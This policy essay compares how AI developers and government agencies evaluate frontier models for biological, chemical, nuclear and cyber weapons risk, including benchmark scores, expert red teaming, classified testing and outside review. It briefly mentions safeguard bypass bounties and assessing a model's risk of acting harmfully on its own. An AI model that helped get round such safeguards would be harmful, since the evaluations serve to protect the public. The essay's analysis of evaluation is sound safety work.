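Despite the weak laboratory results, both companies now treat their strongest models as able to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1. It concluded that Mythos Preview had probably reached it, and in September it applied the same label to Mythos 5.1. In the summary of the September card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it writes that it is hard to be fully confident and that it is treating the model this way to be conservative. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

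Under the precautionary label, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous biology requests as they arrive, restricts who can get an exemption, and rewards people who report ways around the safeguards. If the company is wrong about CB-1, the main harm is that biologists have legitimate questions blocked.

Anthropic has not applied the CB-2 label to any of these models. A model reaches that level if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. In red teaming of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it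 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

The experts described the model as a capable assistant with poor judgement. It kept returning to the same design however they phrased the request, and it revised its optimistic plans only when challenged. Some of its figures were guesses. People who knew the subject caught these errors more often than others did, which is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace a specialist.

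In one exercise, however, Anthropic and an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, asked five teams to use the model to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise.

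That sounds a lot like the substitution CB-2 describes. Anthropic can reply that the specialists weren't necessarily world leaders, that the task was defensive, and that a written plan leaves out testing and production. Five teams is also a very small sample, and outside reviewers at MCNAIR have asked for larger trials with people. Still, the exercise makes the CB-2 decision look like a closer call than the expert ratings do.

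Most of the experts used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's, so the experts may have underrated Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the result.

OpenAI uses two similar levels. A model is "High" if it can give beginners meaningful help with known threats, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. It based the High rating on four written tests, along with red teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies.

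| What the questions cover | Alarm level | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (the VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because the model it tests has learned to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal could hide knowledge. The resulting score is an upper limit on what the model knows. Counting refusals this way changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, where it raises the score by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. If Astra had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the alarm level. The adjustment therefore looks generous but probably doesn't create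 a false alarm.

Astra passed the alarm level for unpublished protocols, which scientists wrote from their own experience, but not for published ones. This is odd, because the opposite would be more likely if models were weak on knowledge that nobody has written down. The alarm levels come from two small groups, of 12 and 19 scientists, so the difference may be due as much to the people in them as to the model.

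For the Critical level, OpenAI now uses four tests of whether a model can predict how biological designs will behave. Astra did not reach the alarm level on any of them. OpenAI says it may change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. It also calls the High label precautionary and says further laboratory studies could change it.

### Keeping the questions private

A good test of dangerous knowledge could itself be an information hazard, so test developers publish the scores but keep many of the questions private. They also withhold questions because models learn from the internet, and a model that had seen the answers during training would get a high score without being able to solve a new problem.

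The simplest method is to restrict who sees the questions. AI developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI wrote its tacit knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published them. For the test on unpublished protocols, OpenAI asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a published paper, they had to change several steps substantially so that neither a model nor a person could look up the answer.

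Evaluators can also replace the dangerous subject with a harmless one. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplies Anthropic and OpenAI with unpublished data on a virus that does not cause disease. The models must predict which altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble properly. The two developers' scores can't be compared, because OpenAI gives its model 5,000 examples with the answers, Anthropic gives none for this virus, and they use different measures of accuracy.

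In another Dyno test, the model receives RNA sequences with a score for each, but isn't told what the scores measure. It must work out the pattern and design sequences that would score higher. Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people since 2018, mostly strong candidates for jobs that combine biology and machine learning. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the best of them. Someone who read the test would learn nothing about pathogens, but the skill it measures would be useful for designing one.

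Proxy questions are safer to ask but harder to interpret. On SecureBio's questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, while biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a sample of them. Anthropic expects a model that scores badly to be of little use for designing a new weapon, but it can't say what score would be worrying, because nobody knows how well this skill carries over to dangerous organisms. It also fears that models could cross an important threshold through a series of small improvements without anyone noticing.

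Because the laboratory trial used a harmless virus, Hong and colleagues could publish far more than a score, including how the tasks worked and where people got stuck. First, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether publication would be dangerous, and approved it.

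## Where governments evaluate biological and cyber risk

The US government also evaluates AI models for biological risk, mostly through an unclassified body that works with the developers. It has planned classified biological evaluations since 2024, but it is unclear whether it has carried any out. Many people outside government understand cyberattacks well, as they do biological risk, but in June 2026 President Trump still ordered a secret test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a secret threshold. Outside knowledge of a subject therefore can't fully explain why biological risk has stayed mostly outside classified evaluation.

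### The 2024 assignments

In October 2024, President Biden divided the work among several agencies in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). He put the AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI in June 2025, in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, which covered risks including biological, chemical and cyber risk. He assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead. He assigned classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks.

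| Risk | Lead for unclassified evaluations | Task for classified evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Energy Department to seek a working capability within 120 days |
| Cyber | AI Safety Institute | NSA to develop a working capability within 120 days |
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Several agencies to write a roadmap within 210 days; Energy Department to set up a pilot project within 270 days |

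Biden's nuclear instructions were the most detailed. He wanted NNSA to have facilities for tests that used Restricted Data, a regularly updated set of automated evaluations, and an interface for human red teams. Starting within 180 days, the Energy Department was to complete initial evaluations of a model within 30 days of receiving it. It also had to send the President a yearly summary of its findings and recommend any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data. Officials had evidently considered that a commercial model might produce such data itself.

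(NNSA was already red-teaming Claude when Biden told it to seek facilities that could use Restricted Data. This fits the possibility that its first sessions did without secret questions, though NNSA may only have lacked the means to run such tests quickly and often.)

For chemical and biological weapons, Biden asked for a plan first. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute were to decide which classified evaluations mattered most, how to protect the secret information in them, and how to keep others from seeing them as "offensive capability development". Homeland Security would advise on whether the proposed evaluations were feasible. The Energy Department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the nuclear task as leading the evaluations and the biological task as coordinating with other agencies.

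Secret research into biological weapons is much more likely to arouse suspicion than secret research into nuclear weapons. The United States openly keeps nuclear weapons, so a secret team that studies how to build one is not surprising. But it has promised under the Biological Weapons Convention never to develop biological weapons. Other members might reasonably be suspicious of a secret government laboratory that tested how much an AI model could help develop them, just as arms control specialists were suspicious of the biodefence centre at Fort Detrick.

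Biden also told the AI Safety Institute to issue guidance to help developers measure whether their models could assist with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. He did not include nuclear weapons. The government seems to have expected developers to do some of the testing for biological risk themselves.

All these deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025, and it isn't clear whether the agencies finished the biological roadmap or started the pilot project. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Biden's version "outdated".

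The public text of Trump's new memorandum doesn't require any agency to evaluate models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk. It is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff quickly and stopping suppliers from switching it off. A classified annex was due by early September and could require such evaluations.

The loss of the written assignment may matter less for nuclear risk than for biological risk. NNSA started working with Anthropic before Biden directed it to, and Anthropic was still describing the partnership in February 2026. The agencies planning classified biological evaluations may have had no comparable work to continue.

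### What CAISI does

CAISI's work with developers has a longer public record. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. NIST doesn't break the evaluations down by subject, so it is hard to tell how many dealt with biology.

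The announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST writes that these "support testing in classified environments", which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations the Commerce Secretary had asked CAISI to lead a year earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported more definitely that the models "will be tested in classified environments". NIST's wording is the better guide, and it implies only that such tests are possible. NIST does not mention biology, and CAISI might want a classified setting mainly for cyber risk.

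CAISI's known work in biology is more modest. It spent a week red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 before the new agreements, and Anthropic did not indicate that the exercise was classified.

The Department of Homeland Security studies which biological attacks would work. In a classified evaluation, its specialists could compare a model's advice with findings that Anthropic's contractors are not allowed to see. They could also design tests around what real groups have tried, which Anthropic knows little about.

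For its unclassified work, CAISI can recruit from the same professions as AI developers do. Steph Guerra, who has a doctorate in cancer research, worked at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to evaluate models for national security risks. She now works on biosecurity at RAND, a research organisation, and discussed the subject in the RAND podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Secrecy law would make such a move much harder for a nuclear weapon designer.

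CAISI has also helped make DualChem, a chemistry test whose results are public. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built it under a partnership with CAISI. The test has 600 questions about ordinary chemistry that someone could also use to do harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for a question. Scale kept the test data private so that developers could not train their models on it.

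In other respects CAISI has become less open. Within days of the June order on cyber risk, news reports said the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISI had stopped publishing research by November. Officials did not have to classify anything to do this, so the government's biological findings could become as hard to see as its nuclear ones without any change in the law.

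CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, and its leadership has changed repeatedly. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In October the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under its own control, according to a report by *The Information* summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could now soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the move might bring CAISI more influence and money.

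Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluates the risks and abilities of advanced models, has about eight times CAISI's annual budget. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, partly for testing, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The same package pays for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in credits for using their models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab's first projects will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it will not start by evaluating AI models.

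### A secret threshold for cyber risk

Comparing cyber risk with biological risk helps show whether open knowledge is enough to keep evaluation open. Security companies break into their customers' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses. Universities teach the methods, and no law makes a software flaw secret as soon as someone discovers it. AI developers can hire cyber experts and publish the results of their own evaluations. If open knowledge were enough, the government would have little reason to treat cyber risk differently from biological risk.

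The US government treats biological and cyber risk differently. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

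Developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing meets the threshold. If it does, they can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose the partners together. This is voluntary, and Trump states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for new models.

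A developer can decline to hand over a model, but it can't stop the NSA from assessing one (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model performed. The NSA could presumably test a model already on sale, as any customer could, but it would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one.

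The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Hickok, who strongly criticises the order, accepts that a published benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that an early look at new models could also help the government with its own cyberattacks as well as its defences, and that it would want to keep this private.

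This second motive shows the difference from biology more clearly. The NSA breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, and NNSA maintains nuclear weapons. Each has cleared staff, secure computers, and secrets about what works, which a good test might reveal. The United States has given up biological weapons, so no American agency has a comparable reason to master them. The nearest equivalents work on defence and are spread across several departments. Biden's timetable reflected this difference, giving NNSA and the NSA 120 days each but asking several agencies to agree on a plan for chemical and biological weapons.

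Other explanations could account for some of this. Cyber tests are quicker to build, because a computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice network, whereas a biological evaluation often needs expert graders or a laboratory. Cyber risk had also become more urgent by June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm. But Biden assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA more than a year before that alarm, so this urgency can't be the main reason. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much is due to an offensive mission and how much to convenience.

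Expertise may also matter more than a formal mandate. NNSA began evaluating Claude without a mandate. The agencies with biological expertise received an assignment in 2024, but it is unclear whether it produced any results.

Open knowledge still matters a great deal, because without it no one outside government can do a useful evaluation. Developers continue to publish their own cyber scores even though the NSA also produces secret ones. For nuclear weapons, a developer can test a model only on unclassified information, and OpenAI concluded that this was not enough. A secret evaluation seems more likely when a government agency has offensive expertise, but it does not necessarily replace the public ones.

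### How the government has applied the order

Officials were already influencing releases before they had finished the cyber framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process in the first eight weeks, with no published criteria or timelines. In that time the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies probably decided that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

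The order is therefore voluntary in a limited sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, treats the action against Anthropic as a separate approach from the order, but a company deciding whether to share its next model would still have reason to consider both. It also notes that the government could miss dangerous systems if large developers don't take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

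The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials said they had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Politico's sources said it covers only the most capable models from American developers, according to Semafor. If so, a powerful foreign model could fall outside the framework, even though attackers could use one against a network.

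The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later the framework was still not public, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). CNA reports that CAISI has some part in the framework, so a civilian body that used to publish its assessments now contributes to a process that outsiders can't examine.

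One objection is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside government checks the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using outside assessors. NNSA probably has similar freedom in its nuclear evaluations, but few outsiders could legally check its work. Many outsiders are qualified to assess cyber risk, so the government has chosen to exclude them.

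De Mooy argues that the government could publish the threshold and still keep its methods secret. Under export controls, companies have long been able to look up which kinds of encryption or computing hardware need a licence, while officials keep their assessment methods classified. An equivalent for AI would be a public list of the cyber abilities that trigger a review. Such a list would be harder to write, because a model's measured skill, unlike the length of an encryption key, depends partly on how someone tests it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their thresholds for biology despite the same difficulty.

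### Whether biology could follow

Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities, but many AI executives and biosecurity specialists expect biology to be the next field that needs protection, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that develops tests in virology and other subjects, told the newspaper that he anticipated "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio". He thought a serious incident involving a commercial system, or even a biological attack, might follow within a year. This is one advocate's forecast, but such an alarm could lead the White House to do for biology what it did for cyber risk.

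Lawmakers could also act first, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), devotes an appendix to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

The government could make a biological threshold secret under its existing powers. It can classify a test it writes itself, and the health secretary has been able to classify information since 2001. Finding someone to run the test would be harder. The Energy Department has secure laboratories, Homeland Security knows most about the threat, and CAISI has relationships with developers, but none of them has the NSA's combination of secret knowledge, technical staff and a clear mission. Most of the virologists who now write and grade biological evaluations work in universities and private companies. The government would have to get many of them security clearances, which takes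 time, or do without their help.

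## What secrecy and openness do to the quality of an evaluation

Secrecy can give evaluators better information, but it can also hide their mistakes. Nuclear and biological evaluations can be compared by asking whether the evaluators know the right answers, what they know about real attackers, whether anyone can catch their errors, how independent they are, and whether their work can survive a dispute between a company and the government.

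### Access to the right answers

NNSA has a clear advantage on nuclear questions, because no private evaluator can lawfully match its laboratories' designers and test results.

Answers to biological questions are easier to get than answers to nuclear ones, but less certain. Expert virologists averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so on most questions the typical expert disagreed with the answer key about at least one statement. As models overtake the experts, developers will find it harder to tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or an insight. A laboratory experiment can settle the matter, but slowly. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out.

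NNSA may know exactly which of Claude's answers are right and still have only a rough idea of how much they would help someone. Measuring that uplift would mean comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and NNSA has not said that it has ever done this. A nuclear trial of this kind would look like the Nth Country Experiment with two teams of physicists, only one of which had the model. Everyone would need a clearance, and the original experiment took about three person-years for a single design.

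### Knowledge of real attackers

AI developers know much less than the government about who wants biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic attributes this partly to "information access restrictions". It has to guess which steps in making a weapon would be too hard for these people, and it builds its tests around that guess.

Measuring only what a model can do could be a serious weakness in an evaluation. In 2006 the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, an American intelligence office, testified that the key questions for intelligence agencies were mostly about what real adversaries intended and were able to do, rather than about technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes his warning that people who look only at technology may end up imagining "nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". A high score on a virology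 test shows that a model could help someone whose experiment has gone wrong, but not that anyone who wants a weapon has got as far as an experiment.

Secret intelligence also has limits, because there have been so few biological attacks that even people with full access have little to study. The Department of Homeland Security once asked intelligence analysts to estimate the odds of each choice a terrorist might make. Outside reviewers rejected the resulting assessment, partly because of how it used those odds.

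Developers can also learn from their users' conversations with their models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (PBS News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). CBS News describes the users as scientists. Intelligence agencies may never have heard of some of them. Their conversations with Claude show where they needed help, which is the information Anthropic said it lacked when it designed its tests.

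But Anthropic sees only Claude users whose requests look suspicious. A careful group might ask innocent-sounding questions or run a model on its own computers. The researchers Anthropic caught may also have had legitimate aims, since the reports describe work that *could* have led to weapons. Anthropic has some information about its users and the government has some about hostile groups, but neither can easily see the other's.

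NNSA is better placed to fill this gap for nuclear risk, because its cleared staff can ask intelligence agencies what foreign weapons programmes and terrorist groups are trying to do. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said whether this information influenced the questions NNSA put to Claude.

### Outside reviewers of a secret assessment

Outsiders rarely see secret evaluations, so it is hard to judge how often they go wrong. But in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security let a committee of outside scientists examine its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the danger that terrorists would use them. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, notes that the department had classified its report Secret and declassified portions so that the committee could publish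 a critique.

The contractor Battelle built the assessment as a set of linked computer models. For each agent, the software followed hypothetical attacks through up to 17 stages, from the decision to attack to the official response. Experts estimated the odds at each stage, and the software combined these with estimates of how many people would die.

The National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that set up the committee, published the committee's findings in 2008. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it, and not to extend the method to chemical or radioactive threats. The department had already rebutted a draft at length in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008).

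| The committee's criticism | The department's reply |
|---|---|
| The assessment treated terrorists' decisions like random events, with odds that experts had fixed in advance | Intelligence analysts considered terrorists' aims when they estimated the odds; the committee's alternatives assume that terrorists know which attack would do most harm |
| It reported each agent's risk only relative to the total, so nobody could recover the actual risk or verify the results | The report explained the method, and senior officials wanted relative rankings |
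| It modelled the spread of disease in more detail than the available data could support | The committee examined a model planned for 2008; the 2006 assessment used that type for only six of the 28 agents |
| Mathematical errors corrupted the results | Only one was a real error, and it did not affect the relative rankings |

The first criticism matters because attackers respond to defences. If the government stockpiled a vaccine against one disease, terrorists might switch to another, but the odds in the software would stay the same until someone revised them. The department reasonably replied that few terrorists could calculate which of several complicated attacks would kill the most people. Red teams that test AI models partly avoid this problem, because they can change their approach when a model refuses.

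The committee had the stronger case on the relative figures. If anthrax accounted for 40% of the total risk, that figure would be the same whether the software predicted ten deaths a year from bioterrorism or ten thousand, but a government would spend very different amounts on defence in the two cases. The department's analysts had produced the published figures by dividing every result by the total, which they left out of the report. In *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, the committee guessed that the analysts had meant well and wanted to soften the starkness of the estimates.

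The only error the department admitted was in a formula for the number of repeated attacks. The department said the error would have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two, while the committee thought it was a factor of about ten. An error that changes every agent's risk by the same proportion does not change their ranking. This supports the department's claim that the mistake did no harm, but it also means that nobody could have noticed the mistake from the published figures alone.

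The committee became much more critical as it saw more. After two days of briefings in August 2006, it called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report. Its members say they changed their minds after receiving the full classified report. The department disputes this, saying its records show it sent copies to the chairman, one other member and the Academies' headquarters in October 2006, before the interim report came out. Even by the department's account, most of the committee had relied on briefings. If NNSA briefed outsiders about its evaluation of Claude without showing them the questions and answers, they might form a similarly generous view.

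The reviewers may also have made mistakes. The department complained that their chapter on disease models relied partly on an email from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had heard most of one briefing and had warned that he'd had only an hour's exposure to the work. The committee kept its criticism in the final report, and Parnell and colleagues repeated it afterwards. The National Academies have other scientists check their reports before publication. But those scientists could not see the classified assessment and had to trust the committee's description of it, so secrecy made any errors by the reviewers harder to catch, just as it did with the department's.

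Most of these criticisms were about probability, computer modelling and presentation, which the committee's statisticians and operations researchers understood as well as any official. Few depended on secret facts about diseases or terrorists. The department's access to secrets had not prevented ordinary mistakes, and NNSA's may not prevent them either. Its weapon designers could mark every answer correctly and still draw too strong a conclusion from too few questions, or give the model too little time on a hard problem.

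The review had some effect. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the Department of Homeland Security said it would adopt all credible and substantiated recommendations. Its 2008 assessment covered economic and agricultural damage more fully, though the department had already planned some of those changes. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the 2008 revisions answered their main objections.

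### Outside reviewers of a published finding

Unlike the bioterrorism review, the outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 required no clearances or declassification. The reviewers read what Anthropic had published about its finding that the model was below CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and responded in the same month. The bioterrorism review took about two years. An AI developer can release several models in that time, so a committee working at that pace would usually be reviewing one the company had already replaced.

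The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was probably below the threshold, but they thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on the opinions of a few specialists. Anthropic may have consulted fewer than ten, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no new automated test for this threshold since May. They expect the problem to get worse, because specialists need time to make their judgements and companies may have less of it before future releases.

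They also found a possible flaw in the RNA design test, in which Anthropic says the model matched the best human participants. People had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computing, a graphics processor, and a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They valued the tokens at $50 and a specialist's work at $150 to $250 an hour. On those prices alone, the human effort was worth $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times as much as the tokens, so their estimate looks a little low. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a machine, but the complaint is reasonable, and Anthropic should test what Mythos 5.1 can do with a larger budget.

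Anyone can repeat that calculation and see where the reviewers' own figures don't quite fit, which isn't possible with NNSA's unpublished work on Claude.

The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 could check only Anthropic's reasoning, whereas the bioterrorism committee could question the people who built the software. The reviewers did not have the model's full answers or the experts' notes, so they probably would not have noticed if Anthropic had miscopied a rating. For this reason, they want a third party to see all the unpublished evidence and report its conclusions. Anthropic gave outside assessors a near-final version of the model to study the risk that it might act on its own in harmful ways, but disclosed no similar arrangement for chemical and biological weapons.

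Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. It had already acknowledged some weaknesses, including reduced confidence in the expert ratings. Publishing evidence lets outsiders find problems but doesn't oblige the company to fix them.

### Independence

Developers have a conflict of interest. They choose which threat to test for, pay the contractors, decide what result counts as dangerous and decide whether to release the model, and they lose money if they don't release it. Contractors who want more work may hesitate to design a test that stops a profitable product. This doesn't mean that anyone has cheated, but most choices in an evaluation are matters of judgement, and a company can repeatedly choose the option that suits it without publishing a false number.

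Government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their pay, but their agencies are often the developer's customers. When NNSA's work with Claude became public in November 2024, Axios observed that AI companies were racing to get government contracts. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each.

The NSA, whose director both sets and applies the secret cyber threshold, has a more direct conflict of interest. Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was also starting to use Anthropic's Mythos for its own cyberattacks, with about six Anthropic employees working inside the agency to help. An agency that wants to use powerful models might set the threshold low to see more of them early. It might also be slow to restrict a supplier it relies on.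 Outsiders can't tell whether either motive has had any effect.

CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of these cyber reviews, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but he did not tell customers what the review found.

Publishing a threshold makes some of the effects of a developer's conflict of interest visible, though it doesn't remove the conflict. When Anthropic changed the alarm level in its virology trial, readers could see both numbers and decide whether to believe the explanation. The NSA could change its threshold without anyone outside government finding out. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said whether a nuclear risk threshold exists.

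### Continuity and the 2026 break

In February 2026, Anthropic described its nuclear partnership in the Opus 4.6 card and also fell out with the US government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued in a public statement that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

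On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries, according to R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?*. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the military six months to phase it out.

NNSA's partnership was now in doubt. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson did not say whether red teaming had stopped. A review of contracts might have let the evaluations continue, but Trump's order probably covered them, because NNSA staff could hardly question Claude without using it.

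Hegseth's designation had less legal force over NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department. Anthropic argued that the designation restricted only the use of Claude in military contracts, but Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could deal commercially with Anthropic. His ban, taken literally, would have covered Amazon Web Services, through which Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use. Federally funded laboratories weren't sure what they were allowed to do, and some compliance teams froze new uses of Claude while they found out.

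Relations later improved, though unevenly. Anthropic lost an attempt to block the designation, according to the headline of a video published with Chakraborty's *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (2026). Poulson reports that the government restored the company's status as a federal contractor on 12 June, and that in July the Federal Communications Commission restarted a small trial of Claude that it had cancelled in March. Between those two events, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (23 June 2026). The government also imposed separate restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models and then lifted them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

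Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the nuclear evaluations stopped or have resumed. If they stopped in March, Anthropic may have released several stronger models that no cleared expert had examined. Its newer cards have no nuclear section, but that doesn't show whether the evaluations stopped, because the company also removed nuclear weapons from its thresholds at about the time of the break.

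Anthropic could have kept running its nuclear classifier without NNSA. But updating the agency's list of warning signs might require information that Anthropic can't lawfully get elsewhere, and no other organisation in the United States could take over the red teaming.

Biological evaluations are easier to continue because Anthropic could replace a contractor that withdrew, and its own staff could run most of the automated tests. Hegseth's announcement might still have deterred consulting firms with military contracts.

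Anthropic keeps publishing results from its biological trials, but it has changed the trials so often that results for different models are hard to compare. NNSA may have kept its nuclear questions the same from one model to the next, which would make its results better for tracking change over time, but it hasn't said whether it did.

### Cleared reviewers from outside the agency

The government can combine secrecy with outside criticism by giving security clearances to scientists who work elsewhere, and it already does. JASON, a group made up mostly of university scientists, has advised it on secret defence questions since the Cold War. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own advisory panel, publishes its unclassified reports and executive summaries and keeps its Secret reports on a classified network, according to its *DSB Reports* page.

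A similar panel could examine NNSA's evaluation of Claude and publish a short summary with its opinion of NNSA's conclusions. The summary could include how many people took part, how long they had, and whether they used a version of the model without safety training. Publishing the number of testers would reveal nothing about how to build a bomb. Not every panel member would need to have designed a weapon, because a statistician with a clearance could find the kinds of mistakes that the bioterrorism committee found.

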